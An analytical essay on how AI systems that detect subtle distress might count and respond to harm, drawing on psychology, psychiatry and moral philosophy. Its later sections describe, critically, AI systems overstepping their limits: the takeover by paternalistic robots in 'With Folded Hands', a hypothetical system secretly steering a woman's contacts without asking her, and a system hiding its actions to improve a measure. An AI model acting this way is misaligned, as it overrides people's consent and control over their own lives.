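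Alloula and colleagues separate two steps in a verdict: understanding the case and applying the definition to it. They tested the first by explaining new slang and recent events that the judges might not know. This raised the judges' average score on a standard measure of accuracy by 0.06, or about 10%. But the judges that made the most use of new facts were not consistently the ones that followed new definitions. A developer therefore can't assume that a system that understands people better will also apply the developer's rule to them better.

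This evidence is limited because the judges assessed requests for content, not people's distress, and newer models may follow definitions better. Alloula and colleagues also cite a study by Weng and colleagues in which some judges did adapt when a strict definition became more lenient.

### When a discovery should change the definition

Detection is harder to separate from redefinition than the arithmetic suggests, because a discovery can be a good reason to revise a concept. Even the case of newborn pain is somewhat ambiguous. In a 1987 review, Anand and Hickey wrote that pain in newborns was difficult to evaluate because people generally define pain as subjective. If "pain" meant only what a person can describe, no newborn could be in pain, and accepting stress hormones as evidence would change the definition. Most people would say that what matters is the feeling, and that a description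 is just one way to find out about it. But Anand and Hickey also reported an older argument that newborns might not remember pain and so could not interpret it as adults do. Someone who believed this may have disagreed with Anand partly about what pain is, as well as about what babies feel.

Research may justify redefining thyroid cancer. If most very small tumours never grow, doctors could reasonably decide to reserve the word "cancer" for those likely to cause trouble. *Preventing overdiagnosis* (2012) suggests that evidence of harm to healthy people may force doctors to revise how they define disease. A definition that could never change would preserve old mistakes, including any that led people to overlook suffering.

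Concepts of harm can therefore change for good reasons, but whoever changes one should say so and justify the change separately. In the example of the 100 people, evidence that 50 of them are lonely supports the new model but gives no reason to move the baseline from 50 to 60. A developer who wants the higher baseline needs another argument, perhaps that people at 55 would themselves say their lives were going badly. Concept creep is hard to evaluate partly because people seldom state such arguments when a word's meaning broadens.

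Declaring a change also means publishing the count under both definitions for the same people, as statistical agencies often do when they redesign a survey. The developer would report 500 with the old baseline and 1,000 with the new one. Readers who accepted the new model but rejected the new baseline could still use the 500 figure.

Some cases will remain unclear, such as whether a chatbot's narrated hug counts as a claim to have a body. Treating these as redefinitions is safer, because a wrongly declared change leads to some unnecessary discussion, while an undeclared one can give a system a larger task that nobody agreed to. The same procedure would work for an AI system that came to think its own rule overlooked a kind of suffering. It could report the total under the existing rule, separately report the additional harm under its proposed revision, and keep using the existing rule until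 people decided whether to change it.

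## Distress that a more detailed model would stop counting as harm

A more detailed model can also count less harm. A system that registers only tears may count someone crying at a film and someone crying in a hospital corridor as equally harmed. A better model might show that the first person is enjoying the evening, or that the second will soon recover.

Suppose a system classifies 20 people as "upset" and gives each of them a wellbeing score of 20. With the baseline at 50 and no threshold, the total shortfall is 600. A more detailed model distinguishes 8 people who are enjoying a sad film, and score 70, from 12 who really are at 20. The total shortfall drops to 360 because only those 12 are below the baseline.

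This is consistent with the earlier result that a split can't lower the total, because that result applies when the average stays the same. The true average of these 20 people is 40, but the system had used 20. If it had used 40, it would have counted only 200 before the split, and the finer model would have raised the total to 360. Without a threshold, detail lowers the total only where the system's old average for a category was too low, and by enough to outweigh the effect of the split. In this example, the old average has to be below 32.

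The lower total requires a new definition of harm only if the current one is a list that scores crying at 20. A general rule for weighing the good and bad in a person's experience can produce the lower total without being changed.

### Sadness, fear and pain that people enjoy

In *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (2013), Rozin, Guillot and colleagues asked 243 American students and 147 people from an online work site how much they liked 29 experiences that are usually unpleasant at first. They rated each one from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as they liked anything). The table shows some of the students' answers.

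| Experience | Rated above 50 | Rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrill rides | 74% | 5% |
| Sad music | 61% | 4% |
| Crying at sad films or novels | 55% | 9% |
| A burning mouth from spicy food | 43% | 13% |
| Frightening films | 42% | 12% |
| Flashes of cold pain, as in a cold shower | 14% | 31% |

The online participants, who were older, rated most items lower. People within each group also disagreed, so no single value for "crying at a film" would suit everyone. A system would need information about the person as well as the situation.

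Rozin and colleagues call this kind of enjoyment "benign masochism". The body reacts as if something were wrong, and people enjoy the reaction because they know they are safe. Nobody seems to enjoy nausea, perhaps because it usually means something really is wrong.

The strength of a reaction is therefore a poor guide to harm. In a smaller group, 59% of those who answered agreed that their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could put up with, and 37% agreed with a similar statement about sad music. A system that judged harm by heart rate could find the most harm where these people were enjoying themselves most. But it couldn't safely ignore a high heart rate, since a slightly scarier ride might be unbearable.

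The total also depends on how the system treats mixed feelings. Suppose a film's scary scenes take 20 points from a viewer's wellbeing and the excitement adds 30. The formula used so far adds up each person's feelings before comparing the result with the baseline, so a viewer who started at 60 ends at 70 and is unharmed. A system that scored each feeling separately would count the fear as harm, and would count more harm as it learned to distinguish more feelings.

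Some pain also brings later benefits. *Gaining the Upper Hand* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in ice water for 90 seconds and then ate a chocolate biscuit. They enjoyed it more than people who had held a hand in room-temperature water. A system that judged each moment separately would count the cold as harm, and the extra pleasure would not offset it.

### Bad feelings that people want or accept

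People sometimes want an unpleasant feeling without enjoying it. Someone who reads about an atrocity may want to be angry, and would think less of themselves if they weren't. *The Secret to Happiness: Feeling Good or Feeling Right?* (Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 2,324 students in eight countries. Students who felt the emotions they wanted to feel tended to be more satisfied with their lives, even when those emotions were unpleasant. About one in ten wanted to feel more of emotions such as anger than they did.

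A desire theory of wellbeing can treat anger that a person wants to feel as harmless, or even as good for them. Hedonism still counts the unpleasantness of the anger as harm, so a more detailed model would count less harm only if being angry also made the person feel better in some other way.

Accepting a feeling is different from wanting it. Ford, Lam and colleagues (2018) found that people who tended to accept their negative emotions, instead of judging themselves for having them, felt less negative emotion in response to stress. Acceptance may therefore reduce the distress itself. A system that assumed everyone reacts to a setback as badly as the least accepting people would overestimate the harm under either theory.

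### Stressful lives that people find meaningful

A person may also value the activity that causes the distress. For *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 adults three times over a month. Participants rated how happy they were and how meaningful their lives were, using their own understanding of both words.

People under more stress were less happy than others who found their lives equally meaningful (a correlation of −0.47), but they found their lives slightly more meaningful than others who were equally happy (0.18). Worry and past misfortunes followed the same pattern. Parents who spent more time looking after their children also reported more meaning, but no more happiness. People who were more bored reported less of both.

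On average, the more stressed participants found their lives somewhat less meaningful as well as less happy. The positive link between stress and meaning appears only in comparisons between people who are equally happy. Happiness and meaning were strongly correlated, at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, and solving for the correlation between stress and meaning without the adjustment for happiness gives about −0.2.

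Baumeister and colleagues tested many correlations and call their results tentative. The British Psychological Society adds that the findings are specific to North America. The findings are still a reason to treat a stressed parent and a bored office worker as different cases, even if both are equally unhappy.

How a system should treat the difference depends on how it defines harm. If only feelings count, learning that an exhausted father finds his life meaningful matters only to the extent that the meaning makes him feel better. If meaning is part of wellbeing, his wellbeing score might rise from 40 to 55, and his shortfall would disappear.

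### Recovery after a death

A coarse model might predict lasting distress in every widowed person. Bonanno and his colleagues (2002) had an unusual advantage in testing this, because their participants had answered questions about depression before their spouses died. The data came from a survey of 1,532 married people in the Detroit area. Of the 319 who later lost a spouse, 205 completed interviews both 6 and 18 months after the death.

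| Pattern | Depression before the death | Depression afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | Low | Little change | 45.9% |
| Chronic grief | Low | Raised at 6 and 18 months | 15.6% |
| Common grief | Low | Raised at 6 months, back down by 18 | 10.7% |
| Depressed, then improved | High | Lower at 6 and 18 months | 10.2% |
| Chronic depression | High | Little change | 7.8% |
| Other patterns | Varied | Varied | 9.8% |

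The people who improved after their spouse died had been the most critical of their marriages, and none of their spouses had been healthy. For some, the death may have ended years of strain. A system that subtracted the same number of points for every bereavement would score these people as worse off when they had improved.

The resilient group still grieved, reporting some yearning and other symptoms at six months, and nobody had interviewed them in the first weeks. The study also lost more than a third of the widowed people, often because they were ill, had died or refused to take part. Those who stayed had not been significantly more or less depressed before their spouse died than those who left, but they may have coped better with the death.

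Later studies often used *growth mixture modelling*, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by how their scores change over time. Infurna and Luthar (2016) challenged this work in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought*. They reanalysed data on people who had lost a spouse, divorced or become unemployed. The resilient group was the largest under the usual assumptions, which include that every group varies equally in how well its members are doing afterwards and that everyone within a group changes in the same way. When they dropped those two assumptions, the resilient group became the smallest.

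Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016) replied that the reanalysis used different data and time points, and that its models separated the patterns less well. In their view, it even failed to find the people with chronic problems, whose existence researchers widely accept. *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* cites reviews in which about 66% of people were resilient after major stress, but those reviews cover studies that used the disputed method, so they can't settle the argument. Bonanno's 2002 study sorted people with fixed cut-offs instead. That avoids this criticism, but slightly different cut-offs moved some people between groups.

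The two sides disagree less about whether people recover than about how much they decline and for how long. According to ASU News' *It's okay when you're not okay* (2018), Infurna and Luthar think people typically decline somewhat and then return towards normal. Infurna has also said that the declines can last several years.

The length of recovery matters a great deal if a system adds up harm over time. Suppose a woman's wellbeing falls from 60 to 30 when her husband dies, then climbs steadily back to 60. Against a baseline of 50, a one-year recovery adds up to 80 point-months of shortfall, and a three-year recovery to 240. A system that predicted she would stay at 30 for all three years would count 720, greatly overestimating the harm to someone like her even on the critics' view. Her shortfall on the day of the funeral is 20 points in every case, however good the forecast.

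A system that assumed everyone recovers would overlook the harm to people with chronic grief, who made up roughly one in six of Bonanno's participants. A useful model has to tell them apart from the rest.

### Two diagnoses that changed

Psychiatrists have faced the same choice when deciding what to call a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality in its manual, the DSM, from the first edition in 1952. Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists had based their conclusions mostly on patients who came for treatment, and some theories on studies of prisoners.

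In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), Hooker compared 30 gay men who were not in treatment with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, intelligence and education. Two experts on the Rorschach inkblot test rated how well adjusted each man was, without knowing which group he belonged to. Both rated about two-thirds of each group as average or better. When the experts then tried to pick out the gay man's results from each of 30 pairs, one was right 17 times and the other 18, close to the 15 expected from guessing.

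Hooker excluded men who showed signs of serious disturbance, five from each group, so her study couldn't show how common such problems were. The inkblot test was also a weak measure, and the two experts gave the same rating in only 19 of 60 cases. But psychiatrists at the time believed all gay men were severely disturbed, and a sample of well-adjusted gay men was enough to refute that.

The profession mostly ignored this research until gay activists disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. Drescher calls their activism the most significant catalyst for the change. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer then reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired functioning. The association adopted this as a test for disorders, decided that homosexuality did not meet it, and removed the diagnosis in December 1973. The change combined better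 information about gay people with a new definition of disorder.

The association still kept a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to the same sex and wanted to change, and removed the last version of it only in 1987. Critics had asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were also mentally ill. The patients' distress was real, but a more detailed account would have included the stigma they faced, which the diagnosis itself added to. Someone using that account would stop counting a supposed illness as harm, and might also count the harm that other people did by treating it as an illness.

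The DSM's fourth edition had a "bereavement exclusion" that generally prevented doctors from diagnosing major depression in the first two months after a death. The fifth edition dropped it in 2013. According to *Toward psychiatry as a ‘human’ science of mind*, Allen Frances, who had led work on the fourth edition, objected that the change confused mourning with melancholia. Carmine Pariante defended the change in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, because it allowed people who were clinically depressed soon after a loss to be diagnosed. Both men knew that these patients were bereaved, but they disagreed about how that should affect diagnosis.

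In 2022 the association added prolonged grief disorder. An adult qualifies only if the death was at least 12 months ago and they have longed for the dead person, or been preoccupied with them, nearly every day for the past month. They must also have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as numbness or intense loneliness, and significant distress or difficulty functioning. The grief must clearly exceed what their culture expects. The World Health Organization's version, from 2018, requires only six months since the death.

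Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, argues that researchers still have no clear way to separate the disorder from normal grief. Some studies suggest that the two differ only in severity, which would make any cut-off arbitrary. An estimated 49% of people bereaved by unnatural deaths have grief that researchers class as pathological, so the reaction is close to typical. Eisma also points out that in many countries, insurers or health services pay for care only after a diagnosis.

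A typical reaction can still be terrible to live through. Learning that someone's grief is normal is a reason not to call it an illness, but the person is just as badly off.

### When people have learned to live with it

Much of the case for counting less distress as harm relies on what people say they value, but they may call their suffering worthwhile because they had no choice about it. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when it has adjusted to the available options. Jon Elster discussed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He was concerned with adjustments people make without noticing, not deliberate decisions to want less.

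Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. The women did heavy work for less pay than the men and had no chance of promotion, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance doesn't show that a person is being treated well. On her view, a system that accurately observed how little Jayamma resented her situation would be wrong to count less harm as a result.

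Serene Khader is more cautious about overruling people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that deprived people often make reasonable trade-offs, such as accepting bad terms in one part of life to protect something they care about more. She treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up in better ones.

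The objection is weak against the evidence on sad music, because Rozin's participants could have listened to something cheerful. Widowed people did not choose their loss, but Bonanno's results are based on how often they felt sad or slept badly, not on whether they thought the loss had been worth it. The objection is stronger against the evidence on meaning, because Baumeister and colleagues themselves suggest that people may cope with misfortune by finding meaning in it, and someone who does this may have been better off without the misfortune.

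A system could also overuse the objection. If it dismissed every contented answer from a poor person as adaptive, nothing that person said could show that they were all right. Khader's last condition offers a partial check, since researchers can see whether people change their minds when their circumstances improve. A related test is to ask what someone would approve of if they were well informed.

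### Which way the total moves

In the earlier example of 100 people, the system classified 10 as "in distress" at 20 and 90 as "fine" at 60, for a total harm of 300. Each person classified as "in distress" who turns out to be above the baseline takes 30 points off the total. Each "fine" person who turns out to be lonely, at 40, adds 10. If 18 people turn out to be lonely, the total falls only if at least 7 of the 10 "in distress" turn out to be above the baseline.

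People the system already classifies as fine add nothing to the total harm, so more detail about them can only raise it. More detail about people it classifies as distressed can raise or lower it. Whether the total rises or falls therefore depends largely on the source of the old estimates of well-being. An estimate is likely to be too low for the wider group if it was based on outward signs such as tears or on patients in a clinic, as psychiatrists' picture of gay men was, and too high if it was based on the absence of complaints.

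To find out which error is larger in a particular area, researchers could take random samples of the people a system calls distressed and those it calls fine, and study both groups closely over several months. They would need to decide beforehand whether meaning, or wanting to have the feeling, can make up for feeling bad. Both groups are needed because a company that followed up only the people its system flagged would learn how often the system overestimates distress, but would not find the people it had missed.

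## From many small harms to a case for intervening

A system could detect mild distress in millions of people and still do nothing. Whether the number of people affected gives it a reason to act depends partly on whether small harms can add up to something serious, and partly on whether the system has a duty to prevent harm or only to avoid causing it.

### Whether enough headaches outweigh a death

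The formula for perceived harm adds up shortfalls across people, so enough cases of any harm can outweigh any other harm. For example, nine people each 5 points below the baseline count for more than one person 40 points below it.

Philosophers have tested this kind of addition with headaches. Many people believe that no number of mild headaches could justify killing an innocent person to stop them. Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, can't easily hold this belief. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough headaches are worse than those sprains. If the same is true at every step from death down to headaches, and if "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

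A consequentialist could deny one of the steps, perhaps by holding that a death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. A consequentialist could also deny that "worse than" is transitive. But then a death might be better than a million broken legs, the broken legs better than ten billion headaches, and the headaches better than the death. If a trolley driver had to choose one of the three, each option would be worse than one of the others.

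This argument shows only that some finite number of headaches is enough to outweigh a much worse harm. If it took ten of each harm to outweigh one of the next harm up, it would take ten billion headaches to outweigh a harm ten steps above a headache. That is more than one headache for every person alive.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gets to a much smaller number from two judgments that he thinks most people accept:

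- It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

The first judgment makes sense because about five of the five million people would die. The second fits how people behave, though it sounds odd. People drive to the shop for headache pills, and Norcross assumes that the trip carries about this much risk. Together, the two judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

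If it makes sense for someone to take a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a headache, then death is at most a million times as bad for that person as the headache. Five million such headaches would then be at least five times as bad as one death.

Norcross defends the first judgment with a story about poisonous gas in a city and the second with the drive to the shop. Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat these two risks differently. People know from experience that driving rarely kills them, so they treat the risk as zero, but an unfamiliar gas frightens them and they exaggerate the danger. Beckers and colleagues therefore multiply each harm by a weighted probability instead of the real one. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a headache does 1 unit of harm, a death does 10 million, and the weighted probability of death is zero for driving and three times the real probability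 for the gas.

| Event | Harm with real probabilities | Harm with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Five million people drive to the shop | 50 million | 0 |
| Five million people have headaches | 5 million | 5 million |
| One person dies | 10 million | 10 million |
| Five million people are exposed to the gas | 50 million | 150 million |

The weighted column matches how people tend to judge each pair of events, including that one death is worse than the headaches. But about five of the drivers would still die. Beckers and colleagues mention a real example of the same kind of mistake. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. A system that copied people's weights would copy such mistakes. If it used the real probabilities and still rated the drive as worth the risk, Norcross's conclusion would follow.

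Beckers and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty when a policy concentrates harm on an identifiable group, which can be a single person. With a penalty of 20 million, the death in the table would count as 30 million, far more than the headaches. But a fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death. If a system kept finding mild harms, their total would eventually pass 30 million, unless the designers kept raising the penalty.

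### Views that stop trivial harms from outweighing grave ones

Some philosophers accept that small harms matter but deny that they can compete with grave ones. Frances Kamm imagines a rescuer who can either save one person's life or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. She argues that the sore throat should not determine who lives. Critics reply that ignoring it wastes a benefit, since one person will die either way.

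Alex Voorhoeve proposes a more general rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and the rescuer then adds up the claims that count. Under this rule, many cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could.

The main objection is that adding a person whom the rescuer won't help can change which of the others the rescuer should help. Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a tenth as large as the biggest competing harm. A rescuer can spare either nine people a harm of 8 each or 73 people a harm of 1 each. All the harms count, so the rescuer should help the larger group, whose harms total 73 against 72. If the rescuer could also choose to spare one person a harm of 64, the harms of 1 would be too small to count, and the rescuer should help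 the nine, whose harms total 72 against 64. Voorhoeve accepts this result because he thinks a claim's relevance should depend on which claims it competes with.

Adding up small harms to the same person is less controversial. Norcross discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man wearing a device that gives him an electric current. The device has 1,000 settings above zero, and the man receives $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but at the top he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Quinn stipulates that no single step makes the man less comfortable. Norcross answers that some steps must, because the man isn't screaming at zero but is screaming at 1,000.

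A system that ignored every change too small to feel would therefore miss a severe harm. To avoid this, it should apply its threshold to the man's overall shortfall at each setting, not to each step separately.

### Machines told to guard people from harm

Even a very large total of harm doesn't by itself require anyone to act. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that could save five dying patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Their default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, so the patients remain fatally ill. Compared with that default, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. If the hospital also had a duty to prevent harm, and only counted deaths, it would have to weigh five deaths against one.

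Under such a duty, the system in the earlier example of 100 people would have to help 28 of them instead of 10 once it learned to recognise quiet loneliness.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, six years after "Liar!", shows where such a duty could lead. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers with orders "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the basic points of these orders are much the same as those of Asimov's laws. The humanoids offer free trials and tell people that they have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets.

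Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, soon learns that he must hand over his business. The humanoids explain that people no longer need to look after themselves. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is much too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids forbid anything else that might be dangerous. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy, and they do this even to Sledge, the inventor who built them and now wants to stop them. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

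The surgery is a success by the humanoids' standard. Sledge wakes up content and remembers nothing of his former life. If perceived harm includes only unhappiness and injury, his shortfall has disappeared. A system would be unable to tell from the total that it had solved the problem by changing Sledge instead of his circumstances.

The story gives weaker support to the idea that better insight into minds causes the takeover. The humanoids have sharper senses than people, and a single brain controls all of them, but they need neither advantage to see that driving is dangerous. They take over mainly because they must prevent harm, treat small risks as harms, and give no weight to people's freedom. Insight into minds would give them more reasons to interfere.

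Driverless cars raise a milder version of the problem. Beckers and colleagues describe a car that has a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit, and on half as many trips if it drives 20% slower. They score a death as a loss of about a million units and a slightly later arrival as a loss of 0.1. The expected harm per trip is about 1 at the speed limit and 0.6 at the lower speed, so a system that minimised expected harm would slow down every car. In the example, most people still prefer to travel at the speed limit after hearing these figures. Beckers and colleagues account for this by letting people treat the risk as zero. But people may instead understand the risk and choose to accept it, and the expected harm total doesn't take that choice into account.

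### When only mild harms are left

If a system removed grave harms, mild ones would make up a growing share of the harm it perceived. In the example of 100 people, loneliness accounts for 180 of the 480 points of perceived harm, or 37.5%. If the system brings the 10 people in distress up to the baseline, loneliness accounts for all of what remains. This happens without any change in the threshold, unlike in the experiments with blue dots.

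Voorhoeve's rule offers little protection here. It stops headaches from being weighed against deaths, but when nobody is dying, headaches are weighed only against each other. The rule would still matter if a system had to do something serious to people, such as taking away control of their lives, to relieve their mild distress.

A charity with limited staff would help the worst-off people first and might never get to the mildly lonely. Software can run in many copies, so a capable system might be able to help everyone. If its only goal were to reduce total harm, it would have a reason to continue until nobody's shortfall reached the threshold. Whether it should continue depends partly on whether its help works.

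### Trials of early help

Several trials have tested help for people who have mild distress or might develop it. The results are discouraging, although most of these programmes treated whole groups without first finding out who needed help.

The largest is the MYRIAD trial, described in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned UK secondary schools either to offer a mindfulness course or to continue their usual teaching on social and emotional skills. The analysis covered 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, with an average age of about 12. Over ten lessons, teachers taught pupils on the course to pay attention to their thoughts, feelings and surroundings.

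After a year, the course had made essentially no difference to pupils' risk of depression or their wellbeing. The groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations for depression (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) and 0.02 for wellbeing (−0.03 to 0.07). On 5 of 28 other measures, including inattention and panic symptoms, pupils who took the course did slightly worse at one or both follow-ups. With so many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance, but chance alone would be as likely to favour the course.

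The economic results were more favourable. Kuyken and colleagues measured health in quality-adjusted life years, where 1 is a year in full health. Pupils who took the course gained an estimated 0.012 more than the others, although the confidence interval ran from −0.015 to 0.038. At £20,000 per year of full health, a gain of 0.012 is worth £240, while the estimated extra cost was about £7 per pupil. The researchers estimated an 83% probability that the course was cost-effective. A system that added up tiny expected gains across many people could therefore have recommended a course that had no clear effect on mental health.

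Pupils who already had a high risk of mental health problems may have done worse with the mindfulness course. In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) found that high-risk pupils who took the course had depression scores 1.4 points higher just afterwards, on a 60-point scale, than those who had the usual lessons. Their scores were still slightly worse after a year. The researchers describe the differences as too small to matter clinically. Their analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

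Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that these small negative effects had disappeared after two years. In the larger of two groups of schools, pupils who had taken the course scored 1 point higher on a wellbeing scale, but the pandemic had disrupted the study and the researchers could follow up only about 42% of that group. Teachers in the same schools reported less stress if their school had offered the course.

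The measured harm from an Australian course called WISE Teens was larger, but the evidence is weaker. Harvey, White and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the efficacy of a dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention*, compared 563 pupils who had eight lessons on managing emotions with 508 who had their usual classes. Just after the course, the pupils who took it had worse symptoms of depression and anxiety, by 0.22 and 0.28 standard deviations according to The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools*. Most of the differences had gone six months later, but these pupils still reported poorer relationships with their parents.

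Harvey and colleagues did not assign pupils at random, and one group was significantly older than the other. Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens* rates the study "low". Pupils who practised the skills at home tended to do better, but they may already have been more motivated or less distressed.

Psychologists have a longer record with debriefing after trauma, in which a helper takes someone through a frightening event and their feelings about it soon afterwards. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, covered 15 trials of single sessions. Debriefing did not prevent the disorder or reduce distress, and the reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. In one trial with burn patients, 26% of the debriefed patients had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those not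 debriefed. The debriefed patients had suffered more severe burn trauma, which may explain part of the difference.

One possible reason for such results is that drawing attention to distress can make it worse. In a 2023 article about mental health awareness campaigns, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that the campaigns help some people recognise real problems but lead others to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder. Someone who decides that normal nerves are an anxiety disorder may start to avoid parties and become more anxious as a result. Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

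Jones and colleagues think the evidence for a similar explanation of the school trials is weak and easy to overgeneralise. Asking about distress also seems safe in at least some settings. In an Australian school trial, intensive mental health screening did not appear to harm pupils compared with a lighter procedure, and it made them less likely to hold back from seeking help.

These studies don't show that mild distress is untreatable. A course for a whole class is a crude tool, and many of the pupils had little distress to relieve. An AI system that could identify the right people might do better by helping only them. Suppose that help raises the wellbeing of a distressed person by B points and lowers that of someone who was fine by C points. If a share p of the people who receive it are distressed, the average effect is positive only when:

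p > C / (B + C)

If B is 3 and C is 1, the help does more good than harm only when more than a quarter of the recipients are distressed. If only 20 out of 100 are, it adds 60 points and takes away 80.

A system that counted only shortfalls would miss this problem if the 80 people who were fine dropped from 60 to 59, still above the baseline of 50. It would calculate a reduction of 60 in the total shortfall and continue, even though average wellbeing had fallen.

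### If a system could help without side effects

A system that predicted such side effects and counted them as harms would often leave people alone. It would have no reason to give someone a course that would make them more anxious. Doing nothing can be the best option even under a strict duty to prevent harm.

But this restraint depends on the help being clumsy. A system that understood people well enough to detect subtle distress might also learn how to relieve it without making them anxious. Suppose it knows that a lonely woman would be happier if she got back in touch with an old friend. It moves the friend's messages to the top of her inbox and reminds the friend of the woman's birthday. They start meeting again, and her wellbeing rises from 40 to 50. She never learns what the system did, so she doesn't feel watched or manipulated.

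The system has removed 10 points of harm, with no downside counted in the total. Anyone who objects that it should have asked her first needs a reason that would still apply if the help worked perfectly.

### Limits that do not depend on the total

John Stuart Mill offers such a limit in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill allows others to reason or plead with people about choices that mainly affect themselves, but not to force them.

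Mill argues that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else does. This argument would be much weaker against a system that understood people better than they understood themselves. Mill also has two arguments that don't assume people choose well: people develop their abilities by making their own choices, and a way of life can be best for someone partly because that person chose it.

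Better detection creates another difficulty for Mill, because fewer choices turn out to affect only the person who makes them. A woman who ends a relationship hurts her partner, and a man who forgets a birthday may hurt his friend. If every small hurt counted as harm to others, Mill's principle would allow interference almost everywhere. He didn't intend this, and says that winning a competition disappoints the losers but gives society no reason to interfere. The principle therefore needs an account of which harms to others are serious or wrongful enough to count, and a better model of feelings wouldn't supply one.

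In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg bases the limit on a person's right to govern their own life. He compares this right to a country's sovereignty over its territory, which other countries may not violate just because they would govern better. Feinberg accepts what he calls soft paternalism, or protecting people from choices that are not really their own. If someone is about to put arsenic on his food, thinking it is salt, a bystander may stop him. If he knows it is arsenic and has freely chosen to take the risk, Feinberg's principle doesn't allow others to stop him for his own good.

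Soft paternalism could expand as a system learned more about people. Tiredness, habit, loneliness and advertising all influence ordinary choices, and a detailed model might find such an influence behind nearly every decision. If any influence made a choice involuntary, the system could overrule almost anyone while claiming to respect their real will. Feinberg avoids this by requiring only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he applies a stricter standard when the possible harm is more serious or irreversible. But designers would have to set that standard themselves and keep it from rising as the system discovered more influences.

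### Why autonomy needs more than a place in the sum

It may seem simpler to count the loss of agency, meaning control over one's own life, as another harm. The system would then choose the action a that gives the lowest value of:

H(a) + λ · A(a)

H is the harm that remains after the action, A is the amount of agency people lose, and λ is the weight the designers give to agency. Counting lost agency would stop some pointless interference. If moving the woman's messages reduced her agency by 12 points and her loneliness by 10, the system would leave her inbox alone.

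But anything in a sum can be outweighed. If the same interference reduced her agency by only 4 points, the system would go ahead. If taking complete control of one man's life reduced his agency by 1,000 points, the system could justify it by relieving 101 other people of 10 points each. The argument about headaches would apply again, with freedom in place of life. A larger λ would raise the threshold for this result, as a larger penalty did for the group harms, but it wouldn't rule it out.

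Adding up these harms could also give the system new reasons to interfere. A pushy friend, a strict parent or a clever advertisement may reduce someone's agency a little, so a system trying to minimise such losses might start to supervise friendships. And if it measured agency by whether people *felt* in control, it could improve the figure by hiding what it did, or by changing people so that they no longer minded, as the humanoids changed Sledge.

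A limit, by contrast, removes some actions before the system compares totals. Norcross notes that people who are not consequentialists can agree that a world with one more death and no headaches would be better, and still say that nobody may kill to bring it about. Designers could similarly let a system conclude that secretly steering people would make them happier, but forbid it to do so. The system will then sometimes leave in place harm that it could have removed. Without exceptions, the limit could even prevent the system from grabbing someone about to step in front of a bus, so most people would want an exception for emergencies when there is no time to ask.

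Consent is the most direct way to decide which actions are allowed. The system could ask the woman whether she wants help with her social life, and accept a refusal even if it was sure she would benefit. Kuyken and colleagues make a similar argument on practical grounds, that schools should not require pupils to do mindfulness training they dislike when it has no clear benefit and might leave some of them worse off.

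Relying on consent also has weaknesses. A woman who hasn't noticed her low mood may see no reason to accept help. Repeated offers could pressure her, and a persuasive system might get people to agree to almost anything. Designers could limit how often the system may ask and require it to explain what it would do and how to make it stop. Whether people have agreed to something is a separate question from whether they would approve of it if they were fully informed.

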